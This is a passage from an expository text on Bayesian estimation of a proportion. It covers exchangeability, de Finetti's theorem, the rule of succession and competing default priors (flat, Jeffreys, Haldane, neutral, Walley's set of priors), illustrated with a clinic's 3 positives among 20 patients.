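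*The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) uses the definition of exchangeability to explain why Laplace's rule suits sunrises so badly. Most people think it very improbable that the sun will rise tomorrow and fail to rise the day after, but far more improbable that it will fail to rise tomorrow and rise the day after. The two sequences contain the same results in a different order, so for these people sunrises are not exchangeable.

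The English philosopher William Ernest Johnson had already defined exchangeability in 1924, calling it the "permutation postulate". Zabell considers this a real advance on earlier attempts to state what makes the past a guide to the future, because it replaced vague principles such as Mill's uniformity of nature with a precise condition. Earlier writers had argued about whether nature resembles an urn from which we keep drawing balls. Under Johnson's condition, a series of observations resembles draws from an urn to the extent that we judge them exchangeable.

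### De Finetti's theorem

Suppose the series of trials could continue without limit, and someone judges every finite stretch of it exchangeable. De Finetti proved that this person must be certain that the proportion of successes will settle down to some limit. He also proved that there is exactly one distribution F on the interval from 0 to 1 for which

P(a particular sequence with x successes in n trials) = ∫ θ^x (1 − θ)^(n − x) dF(θ), with the integral running from θ = 0 to θ = 1

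for every n and x. F is the person's distribution for the limiting proportion. If F has a density p(θ), then dF(θ) is p(θ) dθ, and the right-hand side is the familiar average over a prior, with independent trials at each value of θ.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with urns. Let K be the number of successes in a series of N trials. Given K, exchangeability makes every order of the K successes and N − K failures equally probable. Drawing all the balls at random, one at a time, from an urn with K red balls and N − K black ones gives the same probabilities. We can therefore reproduce any exchangeable series of N trials with N + 1 urns of N balls each, holding from 0 to N red balls. We choose an urn with the probability the person gives to its number of red balls being the total number of successes, then empty it at random.

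As N grows, removing the first few balls changes an urn's composition less and less. If 3 of 20 balls are red, the probability that the first two draws are both red is 3/20 × 2/19, or 0.0158. With 300 red balls among 2,000, it is 0.0224. Drawing with replacement from either urn would give 0.0225. In the limit, the draws from each urn become independent trials with a fixed chance θ of red, equal to the urn's share of red balls. Choosing an urn then amounts to choosing θ, and the probabilities of the different urns become F.

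The theorem answers the objection raised by Keynes and by de Finetti himself. A doctor who thinks unknown chances are nonsense, but who judges an unlimited series of patients exchangeable, makes the same predictions as someone with a prior for θ. The doctor can treat θ as a long-run proportion without believing in an underlying chance. The theorem does not answer a frequentist who declines to assign probabilities to sequences of patients.

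Zabell goes further and credits de Finetti with solving Hume's problem of induction, the problem of what entitles us to expect the future to resemble the past. The argument is that if we judge past and future trials exchangeable, we must expect future frequencies close to those we have observed in a long series, to be consistent. That credit seems too generous, because the argument also needs a prior that leaves some probability around the observed rate. A doctor who is certain that θ is 0.10 judges the patients exchangeable but never learns anything from them. Judging the patients exchangeable also means already treating the untested ones as similar to the tested ones, and a follower of Hume would ask what entitles the doctor to do that.

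### Two balls in an urn

De Finetti's formula can fail when the series is finite. If you draw both balls from an urn that holds one black and one white, the sequences black–white and white–black each have probability 1/2, and the other two are impossible, so the draws are exchangeable.

No prior for θ, the chance of black, gives these probabilities. Two blacks have probability zero, so the average of θ² would have to be zero, which means that θ is certainly 0. But two whites also have probability zero, so the average of (1 − θ)² would have to be zero, which means that θ is certainly 1.

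A mixture of independent trials cannot make results negatively correlated. A first success raises the probability of a second, or leaves it unchanged if θ is known. In the urn, however, drawing black makes a second black impossible, and the correlation between the draws is −1.

Such a series can't be extended to a third draw, because at least two of the three balls would have to match, and exchangeability would make a match between any two draws impossible. In general, the correlation between any two of N exchangeable results is at least −1/(N − 1), because otherwise the total number of successes would have a negative variance. This lower limit is −1 for two trials, about −0.0001 for 10,000, and zero for an unlimited series.

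Real populations are finite, so the theorem never applies to a clinic exactly, but the error is small if the sample is a small part of the population. If 20 people are drawn from a population of 10,000, drawing with replacement differs from drawing without replacement only when someone is drawn twice. The 20 draws contain 190 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the same person, so the probability of a repeat is at most 0.019. Replacing the real sample with independent trials therefore changes the probability of any result by at most 0.019. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, review theorems that use this comparison and prove two new ones for results of any kind, not only successes and failures.

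### A rule of succession for a finite urn

We can also avoid the infinite series. In 1799 the Swiss mathematicians Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier considered an urn with a known number of balls and an unknown number of white ones. They treated every possible number of white balls as equally likely and drew balls without putting them back. After x white balls in n draws, the probability that the next ball is white is (x + 1) / (n + 2), as in Laplace's rule of succession, whatever the size of the urn. The English philosopher C. D. Broad made the same calculation in 1918 for the case where every ball drawn has the same colour, and several others had made it in between.

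For example, suppose the clinic's whole population is 21 people, and the doctors think every total from 0 to 21 positives is equally likely. They test 20 people and find 3 positives, so the total must be 3 or 4. If the total is 3, the untested person is negative, and the chance of leaving out one of the 18 negatives was 18/21. If the total is 4, the untested person is positive, and the chance of leaving out one of the 4 positives was 4/21. Since the two totals were equally likely beforehand, the odds are now 18 to 4 in favor of 3, and the untested person is positive with probability 4/22. The probability for the next person tested would be the same in a population of a million, if every total were again equally likely.

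The Victorian historian of probability Isaac Todhunter called the agreement with Laplace "remarkable". Zabell shows that it follows from exchangeability. As the row of urns shows, the probabilities for the total number of successes in an exchangeable series of N trials determine the probability of every sequence. Prevost and L'Huilier assumed that each total from 0 to N has probability 1/(N + 1). A flat prior for θ gives each total that same probability, as Bayes knew. The two models therefore agree on every probability for the first N trials, including those given by the rule of succession. In both, the sequence success, failure, success, success has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, or 1/20.

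The finite version replaces the unknown chance with an unknown number of white balls in the urn, and Keynes did not object to uncertainty about that number. The doctors can restate their prior in the same way. If they give the number of positives in a population of 10,000 a beta-binomial distribution with parameters 2 and 18, their predictions will be exactly the same as with a Beta(2, 18) prior for θ. After 3 positives in 20, they will give the next patient a 12.5% chance of being positive.

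De Finetti published a rule in 1937 that covers every exchangeable series. Gnedin derives it in terms of odds. After x successes in n trials,

odds of success on the next trial = [(x + 1) / (n − x + 1)] × [P(x + 1 successes in n + 1 trials) / P(x successes in n + 1 trials)]

where both probabilities are the ones the person held before any trials. Someone who thought all totals equally likely has a ratio of 1 in the second bracket and gets Laplace's rule. Doctors with the Beta(2, 18) prior thought 4 positives in 21 only 0.643 times as probable as 3 in 21. Their odds are 4/18 × 0.643, or 1 to 7, which is again 12.5%. The rule even works for the urn with two balls. Two blacks in two draws had probability zero, so after one black the odds of another are zero.

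### Why a beta distribution?

Exchangeability places no restriction on F, which could be a beta distribution, a mixture of several, or a distribution with no convenient formula. We need a further assumption to single out the beta family.

In 1924 Johnson treated all possible combinations of counts as equally likely, which gives Laplace's rule and its extension to more than two categories. Broad judged that Johnson's appendix contained very good mathematics and very bad probability. Johnson was not satisfied with the assumption either, and a more general assumption appeared in 1932, after his death. The statistician I. J. Good later named it the sufficientness postulate. Under this postulate, the probability that the next case belongs to a given category depends only on the number of cases so far and the number in that category, not on how the other cases divide among the other categories.

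Suppose the clinic sorts patients into uninfected, infected with strain A and infected with strain B. The postulate requires that the probability of strain A in the next patient depend on how many of the 20 had strain A, however the others split between strain B and no infection. Johnson only sketched his proof, and Zabell (1984), in *W. E. Johnson's "Sufficientness" Postulate*, completes it. The main step is short:

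- Imagine that one of the 20 patients had strain A instead of strain B. The count of uninfected patients is the same, so the probability for that category is the same.
- The three probabilities add up to 1, so the probability of strain A must rise by exactly as much as the probability of strain B falls.
- The rise can depend only on the count for A, and the fall only on the count for B. Because uninfected patients can make up the difference, these two counts can vary separately, so the rise and the fall must equal the same constant.

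The probability of each category is therefore a straight-line function of its own count. With exchangeability, and if the trials are not independent and the categories are treated alike, Johnson's formula follows:

P(next case in category i) = (nᵢ + k) / (n + tk)

Here nᵢ is the count for category i, t is the number of categories, and k can be any positive number if the series is unlimited. The corresponding prior is a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to several categories.

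This argument doesn't work when the only outcomes are success and failure. The number of successes and the number of trials then determine the number of failures, and the failures can't be divided into further categories that might affect the probability of another success. Every exchangeable series of successes and failures therefore satisfies Johnson's postulate, so the postulate doesn't restrict the prior. For the clinic's original problem, we have to assume the straight line directly.

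If we do, the probability of success after x successes in n trials is (x + α) / (n + α + β). Zabell points out that α and β can be negative if the series is finite. The standard case is drawing without replacement from an urn of known composition. For an urn with one ball of each colour, α = β = −1, so after one black ball, the probability of another is (1 − 1) / (1 − 2), or zero. The constants can't be negative in an unlimited series, because n + α + β would eventually reach zero.

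The philosopher Rudolf Carnap rediscovered much of Johnson's work while looking for a logic of induction. His "continuum of inductive methods" (1952) is Johnson's formula with λ (lambda) in place of tk. For two categories, λ is the prior count of a symmetric beta prior. With λ = 0, the clinic would predict the observed rate, 0.15. With λ = 2 it would follow Laplace's rule and predict 0.18, and with λ = 20 it would predict 0.325. As λ grows without limit, the prediction approaches 0.5 whatever the data. But logic doesn't determine the value of λ. These methods also pull every estimate towards one half, which makes no sense for an infection that doctors expect to be uncommon. In his last work Carnap dropped the requirement to treat the categories alike.

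Diaconis and Ylvisaker proved that if the posterior mean is a linear function of the number of successes for every sample size, and θ is not already known, the prior must be a beta distribution. (A prior that allows only the values 0 and 1 also gives a linear posterior mean, so we have to exclude it.) Their proof uses the moments of θ, which are the averages of θ, θ², θ³ and so on. Given the prior mean and variance, linearity fixes the probability of another success after any unbroken run of successes. Multiplying these probabilities gives every moment of θ. Some beta distribution has these moments, and no other distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 can have the same ones.

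The condition has to hold at every sample size. For a single n, linearity restricts only the first n + 1 moments, so any prior that shares those moments with a beta distribution meets the condition. Such a prior also gives the same probabilities as the beta to any series of up to n + 1 results. For instance, a prior that gives equal probability to θ = 0.035 and θ = 0.165 has almost the same mean and variance as Beta(2, 18), so the two priors make nearly the same predictions for the first two patients, but very different predictions for the first 200.

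Is a straight line a reasonable thing to assume? It means that each extra positive among the 20 patients raises the doctors' estimate by the same 0.025, whether it is the third positive or the twelfth. The hedged prior behaves differently:

| Positives among 20 | Estimate from Beta(2, 18) | Estimate from the hedged prior |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.127 |
| 6 | 0.200 | 0.219 |
| 9 | 0.275 | 0.388 |
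| 12 | 0.350 | 0.582 |

Both columns come from exchangeable series. The hedged prior's estimates climb faster after six positives because the doctors are starting to doubt their earlier experience, and many doctors would want to react that way. So the theorems don't show that a rational person must use a beta prior, only that anyone who does has assumed that no result, however surprising, changes the relative weight of prior and data. The choice of prior matters most in small samples.

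Johnson's postulate can also be a poor assumption where it has content. Good complained that it makes no use of how many categories have turned up once, twice and so on, which is useful evidence when nobody knows how many categories there are. A biologist who catches 20 insects of 20 different species has more reason to expect a new species next than a biologist whose 20 insects belong to two species. *On Johnson's "sufficientness" postulates for features-sampling models* (2021) reviews the versions of the postulate that statisticians have developed for problems where the number of species has no fixed limit.

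### Jaynes's A_p distribution

In *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003), E. T. Jaynes proposed another way to make sense of a probability of a probability. Someone might give a probability of 1/2 both to heads on a carefully examined penny and to there having once been life on Mars. Another few tosses would hardly change the probability of heads, but one good rock sample could completely change the probability of past life on Mars. Jaynes wanted to represent this difference within probability theory.

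For any proposition A, Jaynes introduced a set of further propositions A_p, one for each number p from 0 to 1. Each A_p satisfies the rule

P(A | A_p, E) = p

whatever other evidence E may be. To accept A_p is to hold that the probability of A is p regardless of anything else one learns. A person's evidence then gives a density over the different A_p, and the probability of A is the mean of that density. The penny has a density tightly packed around 1/2, and life on Mars has a wide one.

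As Jaynes stated it, the rule can't hold for all evidence. If E includes the fact that A is true, the probability of A is 1, whatever p is. The definition therefore has to exclude from E anything that settles A directly.

Statisticians can also reply that the A_p distribution is not new, and for repeated trials they are right. If A is the proposition that the next patient is positive, then A_p plays the same part as θ = p, and the density over A_p is the ordinary distribution for θ in different notation.

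Jaynes's defenders answer that the idea also applies to a single proposition, such as life on Mars, which has no series of trials and no long-run proportion. The density would summarize the evidence, with its mean giving the current probability and its shape indicating how easily that probability could change. This density would be hard to update, however. When a patient tests positive, the doctors multiply their density by θ, because θ is the probability of that result. To update on a rock sample, a scientist would need the probability of finding it given A_0.3, and given A_0.7, and it is hard to see where those probabilities could come from. Ordinary hypotheses about the planet's early climate and chemistry would more naturally give probabilities for the sample, and a scientist who had those would not need the A_p.

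### The weight of evidence

Jaynes's contrast between the penny and Mars is close to one that Keynes drew in 1921. Keynes compared an urn containing equal numbers of black and white balls with an urn containing them in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing white is 1/2 for both, but Keynes held that the argument for this figure has more weight for the urn with the known proportion. By weight he meant the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds to the weight.

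A distribution for θ can represent the difference between the two urns even though both give the same probability for a single draw. If draws are with replacement, a flat prior for the unknown urn has a prior count of 2, and certainty that θ is 1/2 is the limit as the prior count grows without bound.

The sum α + β is a better measure of weight than the narrowness of the distribution. The sum rises by one with every patient, whatever the result, but a surprising result can widen the distribution even though it adds evidence. Keynes knew that weight is connected to the likely size of an error only in some cases.

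Even α + β measures weight only when all the evidence is counts from exchangeable trials. Suppose the doctors learn that their 20 patients came from four households. They now know more, so the weight has increased by Keynes's definition. But people in one household tend to catch the same infections, so the 20 results give less information about θ than 20 independent observations would. The doctors should therefore add a smaller count to their prior, which makes their distribution for θ less sensitive to those results. This lowers α + β even though the weight has increased, so one number can't represent both the extra knowledge and the weaker data.

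## Choosing the prior

The doctors based Beta(2, 18) on their experience with similar populations. Bayes wanted a prior for someone with no relevant experience, and statisticians still disagree about whether he found one.

### Bayes's argument for a flat prior

According to Price's covering letter, Bayes first assumed outright that an unknown chance is as likely to lie in one interval as in any other of equal length. He then came to doubt that every reader would accept this, so he kept it out of the proofs and defended it in a separate note, or scholium. There Bayes argues from the number of successes instead of from θ:

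1. Someone who knows nothing about an event has no reason to expect one number of successes in n trials more than another, so all n + 1 possible numbers are equally probable.
2. On the table, where the first ball is equally likely to stop anywhere, every number of successes from 0 to n also has a probability of 1/(n + 1).
3. The person may therefore reason about the unknown event as if a throw on the table had fixed its chance, which means using a flat prior for θ.

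The conclusion follows only if the flat prior is the only one that makes all the counts equally probable, but for a few trials other priors do too. Suppose θ is either 0.211 or 0.789, with equal probability. Then 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes in three trials each have a probability of 1/4, as under a flat prior. Under this prior, the counts are no longer equally probable with four trials.

So the first premise has to hold for every n. The probability of n successes in a row, which is the average of θ^n, is then always 1/(n + 1), and only the flat distribution has those averages. The argument also assumes that the trials are exchangeable, which is substantial knowledge about the event, so it does not start from complete ignorance.

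Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, credit Stigler with this reading of the scholium. It is attractive because people can observe counts but not θ. Some statisticians still choose the flat prior for this reason. *Empirical Bayes factors for common hypothesis tests* (2023), for example, prefers it because it makes every count equally probable.

### Objections to the principle of indifference

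Bayes's first premise applies what philosophers now call the principle of indifference, that possibilities should have equal probabilities if you have no reason to favour any of them. This principle is a problem to apply because there is usually more than one way to list the possibilities.

The logician George Boole made this point in 1854 with an urn of black and white balls. He treated every possible arrangement of colours among the balls as equally likely, rather than every proportion of white balls. Each ball is then white with probability 1/2, whatever the colours of the others, so earlier draws don't change the probability that a new ball is white. Under this assumption, the probability of 10 successes in 20 trials is 0.18, and the probability of no successes is about one in a million. If every proportion is equally likely, as Bayes assumed, both probabilities are 1/21. Boole concluded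 that the answer depends on the hypothesis we use to fill a gap in the data.

Kass and Wasserman repeat an example from Glenn Shafer about life around the star Sirius. If the possibilities are "life" and "no life", the principle of indifference gives life a probability of 1/2. If they are "life", "planets but no life" and "no planets", it gives life a probability of 1/3. Kass and Wasserman add that this dependence on how the possibilities are divided is seldom a serious problem in practice, because scientists can choose a level of detail that suits the problem they are studying.

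The clinic may find it hard to choose a prior because two sensible ways of sorting patients can lead to different ones. If the doctors sort patients into infected and uninfected, a flat prior on the infected share has a mean of 1/2, and 3 positives in 20 give an estimate of 4/22, or 0.182. If they instead sort patients into uninfected, strain A and strain B, and spread their prior evenly over all combinations of the three shares, the total infected share has a Beta(2, 1) prior. That prior has a mean of 2/3, and the same data give an estimate of 5/23, or 0.217.

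In 1886 the physiologist Johannes von Kries criticised the principle for treating ignorance as a reason. Zabell explains that von Kries and others replaced it with a "principle of cogent reason", under which possibilities are equally probable only if we have knowledge about them and that knowledge is symmetrical. We know that a die has six similar faces, so we can treat them as equally probable. The doctors have no such knowledge to justify treating infection rates of 5% and 95% the same way.

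Zabell doubts that anyone can state von Kries's principle precisely without making it nearly empty. He thinks the only satisfactory version is that possibilities are equally probable when we judge them equally probable. He also doubts that total ignorance is possible, because anyone who understands the description of an event already knows something about it. Keynes asked whether a person who knows no Arabic should give every statement in Arabic an even chance of being true.

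### Flat on which scale?

R. A. Fisher raised another objection to the flat prior in 1922. A flat prior for θ is not flat for other quantities that describe the same population equally well.

The probability that two randomly chosen people are both infected is θ². With a flat prior for θ, the probability that θ is below 0.5 is 0.5. With a flat prior for θ², that probability is 0.25, because θ is below 0.5 exactly when θ² is below 0.25. A doctor who claims to know nothing about θ must also claim to know nothing about θ², but can't use a flat prior for both. A flat prior for θ² gives θ the density 2θ, which is Beta(2, 1) again.

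Fisher's example used an angle φ, defined by sin φ = 2θ − 1, which he considered just as good a measure of the chance as θ. A flat prior on φ leads to different conclusions from a flat prior on θ.

Bayes's argument from counts resolves this problem, since the number of positives among 20 patients is the same whether the doctors think in terms of θ, θ² or an angle. But it doesn't resolve the problem of the two strains. There are 231 ways to divide 20 patients among three categories (uninfected, first strain and second strain), and k infected patients can divide between the strains in k + 1 ways. If all 231 are equally probable, the probability that nobody is infected is 1/231, and the probability that everybody is infected is 21/231.

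### Jeffreys's rule

The Cambridge geophysicist Harold Jeffreys defended priors for ignorance against Fisher for decades, but he changed his mind about what they were. Kass and Wasserman quote his 1931 view that a proposition has "one and only one probability" on given data. By the 1950s he thought scientists could choose a prior by international agreement, as they do with units of measurement. Such a prior need not uniquely describe ignorance, but it should at least not depend on the choice of scale.

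In 1946 Jeffreys proposed a rule with that property. The density should be proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, I(θ), which measures how sharply one observation can distinguish θ from nearby values. It is the average squared slope of the log-likelihood. Mira, in *Bayesian Statistics*, works it out for a single patient, with y = 1 for a positive and y = 0 for a negative:

log P(y | θ) = y log θ + (1 − y) log(1 − θ)

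slope = y/θ − (1 − y)/(1 − θ) = (y − θ) / [θ(1 − θ)]

I(θ) = E[(y − θ)²] / [θ(1 − θ)]² = θ(1 − θ) / [θ(1 − θ)]² = 1 / [θ(1 − θ)]

p(θ) ∝ √I(θ) = θ^(−1/2) (1 − θ)^(−1/2)

The third line uses the variance of y, which is θ(1 − θ). The last line is proportional to the density of Beta(1/2, 1/2), the Jeffreys prior.

To see why the scale no longer matters, suppose another doctor works with φ = θ². The slope with respect to φ is the slope with respect to θ multiplied by dθ/dφ, so the square root of the information is also multiplied by dθ/dφ. Converting a density from θ to φ multiplies it by the same factor, so the two doctors get the same probabilities, including 0.5 for a rate below 0.5.

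The Jeffreys prior is flat on the scale of Fisher's angle. As Kass and Wasserman explain, George Box and George Tiao gave a further justification for this prior. On that scale, the likelihood has nearly the same width whatever the data, and different results mostly shift its position. A flat prior there gives equal probability to all regions in which the data could be equally precise.

Few people's actual beliefs would match the Jeffreys prior. It gives a probability of 0.20 to rates below 0.10 but only 0.06 to rates between 0.45 and 0.55. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) asks whether anyone without real prior knowledge thinks extreme values are so much more probable, and concludes that statisticians choose this prior for its mathematical properties. Jeffreys himself was not very attached to it. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (Robert, Chopin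 and Rousseau, 2008) cites a passage in his book where he suggests this prior, then remarks that one may as well use the uniform distribution.

The rule also makes the prior depend on the sampling plan. Sun and Berger (2008), in *Objective Bayesian analysis under sequential experimentation*, show that for a single unknown such as θ, the plan multiplies the prior by the square root of the expected number of trials. If the clinic always tests 20 patients, this is a constant and changes nothing. If it tests until the third positive, the expected number is 3/θ, so the prior becomes

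p(θ) ∝ θ^(−1) (1 − θ)^(−1/2)

If patients are tested until a set number of positives is reached, the Jeffreys prior is Beta(0, 1/2), which is improper. Suppose testing stops at the third positive, which is the 20th patient. The posterior is then Beta(3, 17.5), with a mean of 0.146. If the sample size had instead been fixed at 20, the Jeffreys prior would be Beta(1/2, 1/2), and the same results would give a posterior of Beta(3.5, 17.5), with a mean of 0.167.

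*The Bayesian Way* (2025) considers this a serious limitation, because the same results lead to different conclusions. Box and Tiao accepted that consequence. *Modification of Bayesian Updating where Continuous Parameters have Differing Relationships with New and Existing Data* (2013) agrees with them, because a prior for ignorance should reflect how much the experiment is likely to reveal about each value of θ. In its calculations, posterior probabilities also match long-run frequencies better when each plan has its own Jeffreys prior. That is a reasonable defence of a convention for producing reliable intervals, but it doesn't work for a prior that describes what the doctors believe about the infection, since a decision about when to stop testing gives them no information about the rate.

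### The Haldane and neutral priors

Letting α and β shrink to zero gives another candidate, the Haldane prior, Beta(0, 0), whose density is proportional to 1/[θ(1 − θ)]. *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) points out that this prior is flat for the log-odds, log[θ/(1 − θ)]. The log-odds can be any real number, so a flat curve over them has infinite area and the prior is improper.

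After x positives in n patients, the posterior is Beta(x, n − x), and its mean equals the observed proportion. The clinic's posterior is Beta(3, 17), with a mean of 0.150. The posterior is a proper distribution only if the sample contains at least one positive and one negative. If all 20 patients were negative, it would be proportional to θ^(−1) (1 − θ)^19, which still has infinite area near zero.

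Jeffreys concluded that θ would then certainly be 0, and he rejected the prior as too extreme. Under Beta(0.001, 0.001), a proper prior very close to it, a single negative patient reduces the probability that the next is positive from 0.5 to about 0.001. E. T. Jaynes thought such a large change could be right for some problems. A chemist who has never tried to dissolve a certain compound in water expects it to dissolve either every time or never, so one trial should almost settle the matter. Nobody expects an infection to be present in either every patient or none.

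The name "Haldane prior" is a little unfair to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. Etz and Wagenmakers (2015) note in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* that Jeffreys had derived the same prior eight months before Haldane published it in 1932. Haldane also argued in his paper for using real information. He wrote that in almost all scientific problems we have a rough idea of the prior from similar populations. His example was that the proportion of females in any large area is almost certainly between 0.4 and 0.6.

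In 2011 the statistician Jouni Kerman proposed Beta(1/3, 1/3) as a "neutral" prior, intended to make θ about equally likely to lie above or below the observed proportion under the posterior. For the clinic, which observed 0.15, the posterior probability that θ is above 0.15 is 0.61 with a flat prior, 0.44 with the Haldane prior, and almost exactly 0.50 with Kerman's prior. The median of a beta distribution is approximately (α − 1/3) / (α + β − 2/3) when both parameters are greater than 1, so setting both prior parameters to 1/3 gives a posterior median close to x/n.

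| Prior | Posterior after 3 in 20 | Posterior mean | Probability that θ is above 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | Beta(4, 18) | 0.182 | 0.37 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | Beta(3.5, 17.5) | 0.167 | 0.30 |
| Neutral, Beta(1/3, 1/3) | Beta(3.33, 17.33) | 0.161 | 0.28 |
| Haldane, Beta(0, 0) | Beta(3, 17) | 0.150 | 0.24 |
| The doctors' Beta(2, 18) | Beta(5, 35) | 0.125 | 0.09 |

Jeffreys remarked that an ordinary change of prior makes about as much difference as one extra observation. That is roughly true of the four default priors here. Their means differ by at most 0.032, and one more positive patient would raise the observed proportion by 0.040. The doctors' knowledge makes more difference, especially to the probability of a high rate.

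The choice of prior can matter even when the sample is large. According to D'Agostini's *Inferring the success parameter p of a binomial model from small samples*, it is unimportant only when the number of successes is much larger than α and the number of failures is much larger than β. Suppose the clinic found 3 positives among 2,000 patients. The uniform prior would give an estimate of 0.0020, a third higher than the 0.0015 given by the Haldane prior.

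D'Agostini also suggests testing a default prior by finding its median, the value that θ is equally likely to be above or below, and asking whether an expert would accept an even bet that θ is above it. The flat prior's median is 0.5. No doctor would bet at even odds that more than half the population has the infection, so the flat prior misrepresents what the doctors know. The median of Beta(2, 18) is 0.087, and the doctors might well accept an even bet at that value.

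### Turning knowledge into α and β

The easiest route is through the mean and the prior count. If the doctors expect a rate of about m and want their experience to weigh as much as s patients, then

α = m s and β = (1 − m) s

With m = 0.10 and s = 20, the prior is Beta(2, 18), as if the doctors had already seen 20 patients, 2 of them positive. They can use these imaginary patients to check their choice of s. If testing five real patients would completely change their minds, 20 is too high.

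If they can state a standard deviation σ for their uncertainty instead, the formula for the variance of a beta distribution gives the prior count:

s = m(1 − m)/σ² − 1

Mira applies this approach to three people from a 1962 exchange of letters between Leonard Savage and Jerome Cornfield. One makes the same claim as the tea taster in Fisher's example. A musicologist says he can tell a page of Mozart from a page of Haydn. A drunk says he can predict the toss of a coin. Each is right ten times out of ten.

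| Claim | Prior mean and standard deviation | Prior | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea or milk first | 0.50 and 0.29 | Beta(1, 1) | 0.917 |
| Mozart or Haydn | 0.90 and 0.10 | Beta(7, 0.78) | 0.956 |
| Coin tosses | 0.50 and 0.03 | Beta(138, 138) | 0.517 |

The observed proportion is 100% in every case, and hardly anyone would draw the same conclusion about all three.

Most people find a range easier to state than a standard deviation. Beta(2, 18) has 5% of its probability below 0.019 and 5% above 0.226. So if the doctors are 90% sure that the rate is between about 2% and 23%, and think it is as likely to be below that range as above it, Beta(2, 18) is a good fit. No simple formula converts a range to α and β, but a computer can try different pairs until 5% of the probability lies below the range and 5% above it.

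An expert may find it easier to estimate a count than a probability. Notes from Duke University suggest asking the expert to imagine 1,000 trials and name a number of successes that the actual total is equally likely to be above or below, then a number that the total has a one-in-four chance of exceeding. If the answers are 485 and 600, the best-fitting prior is Beta(4.38, 4.62). The calculation uses the beta-binomial distribution, because the expert is predicting a count.

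People often state ranges that are too narrow, which makes the prior count s too large. The prior's variance is roughly inversely proportional to s, so if a doctor gives a range half as wide as it should be, s will be about four times too large.

### Using an earlier study

Suppose a neighbouring region has published a study with 20 positives among 200 patients. If the two populations were the same, the doctors could add these counts to their own. If they had nothing in common, the doctors should ignore the study. In between, they can multiply the earlier counts by a weight w between 0 and 1:

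α = α₀ + 20w and β = β₀ + 180w

Here Beta(α₀, β₀) is the prior they would have used without the study. Statisticians call the result a power prior because it raises the earlier study's likelihood to the power w. If α₀ and β₀ are close to zero, a weight of 0.1 gives the doctors' Beta(2, 18), 0.5 gives Beta(10, 90), and full weight gives Beta(20, 180). With 3 positives in 20, the estimate is 0.108 at a weight of 0.5, close to the 0.105 at full weight.

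The doctors can choose w by estimating how much rates differ between regions. The study's estimate of its own region's rate has a standard deviation of about 0.021. Suppose the doctors believe that the difference in rates between neighbouring regions has a standard deviation of 0.06. Their uncertainty about their own region's rate then has a variance of 0.021² + 0.06², or about 0.0040, and the formula for s gives a prior count of about 21. The study's 200 patients therefore count as about 21 local ones, so w should be about 0.1.

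A bigger study would hardly help, because even if the neighbours had tested a million people, the variance could not fall below 0.06², or 0.0036, which caps the prior count at 24. Taking a large but only partly relevant study at face value can easily make the prior much too narrow. With results from many regions, the doctors could estimate how much the rates differ instead of guessing.

### When the prior and the data disagree

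Suppose the doctors do take the neighbouring study at face value and use Beta(20, 180), and then 15 of their 20 patients test positive. The posterior is Beta(35, 185), with a mean of 0.159 and a 95% credible interval from about 0.11 to 0.21. The doctors expected a rate of about 10% and saw 75% in their sample, yet the posterior is narrowly concentrated around a rate that neither source supports. Its standard deviation is 0.025, compared with 0.020 if 2 of the 20 had tested positive, as expected. Someone who saw only the posterior couldn't tell that the prior and the sample conflicted.

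A predictive check can reveal the problem. Before looking at the posterior, the doctors use the beta-binomial distribution to calculate the probability of a count at least that extreme under their prior. Under Beta(20, 180), the probability of 15 or more positives in 20 is about 3 in 10 billion. For the clinic's actual result, the probability of 3 or more positives under Beta(2, 18) is 0.32, which is no cause for concern.

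A check may fail because the neighbouring region is a poor guide, because the lab mixed up its samples, or because the 20 patients all came from one outbreak, and the failure alone doesn't show which. The check is also nearly useless for vague priors. Under a uniform prior, every count from 0 to 20 has a probability of 1/21, so no result can look very surprising. If the doctors respond to a failed check by picking a new prior that fits the 15 positives, they use the same data twice and will be overconfident about the result.

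A mixture like the hedged prior avoids this last problem because the doctors decide in advance how to react. With Beta(20, 180) as the main component and 10% of the weight on a flat one, 15 positives in 20 move practically all the weight to the flat component, and the posterior mean is 0.73. But the doctors have to choose the 10% and the shape of the alternative before they know what will go wrong.

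In an early example from 1932, Haldane used biology to set the prior. The primrose *Primula sinensis* has 12 pairs of chromosomes, so two genes chosen at random are on different chromosomes with a probability of about 11/12. If they are, offspring show new combinations of the two traits at a rate of exactly 0.5. If the genes are on the same chromosome, the rate can be anything from 0 to 0.5, and Haldane spread the remaining 1/12 evenly over that range. In his hypothetical data, 160 of 400 seedlings show new combinations. The probability that the genes are on different chromosomes then falls from 0.917 to 0.028, and the estimated rate, averaged over both possibilities, is 0.403. Etz and Wagenmakers think this was the first concrete use of Bayesian model averaging, which combines the estimates from several models according to their posterior probabilities.

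### Using a set of priors

The statistician Peter Walley thought that no single prior could represent ignorance, and in the 1990s he proposed using many at once. In his model for a proportion, the analyst fixes the prior count s but allows the prior mean to be anything between 0 and 1. Every prior in the set updates in the usual way, and the analyst reports the range of the answers:

lowest posterior mean = x / (n + s)

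highest posterior mean = (x + s) / (n + s)

With s = 2, the clinic's 3 positives in 20 give a range from 3/22 to 5/22, or 0.136 to 0.227. This includes the estimates from all four default priors. Before any data, the range runs from 0 to 1, which is a much more natural description of knowing nothing than a single estimate of 0.5. The range also stays the same if the doctors divide the infected patients into strain A and strain B, so it avoids the problem with the principle of indifference.

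The data don't determine s, however, so someone still has to choose it. Walley suggested values of 1 or 2. With s = 1 the range is 0.143 to 0.190, about half as wide as with s = 2. The model also leaves out what the doctors at the clinic already know. Its set includes priors with a mean of 0.99, which none of them would take seriously. If they restricted the set to priors with a count of 20 and a mean between 0.05 and 0.20, the posterior means would range from 0.100 to 0.175.

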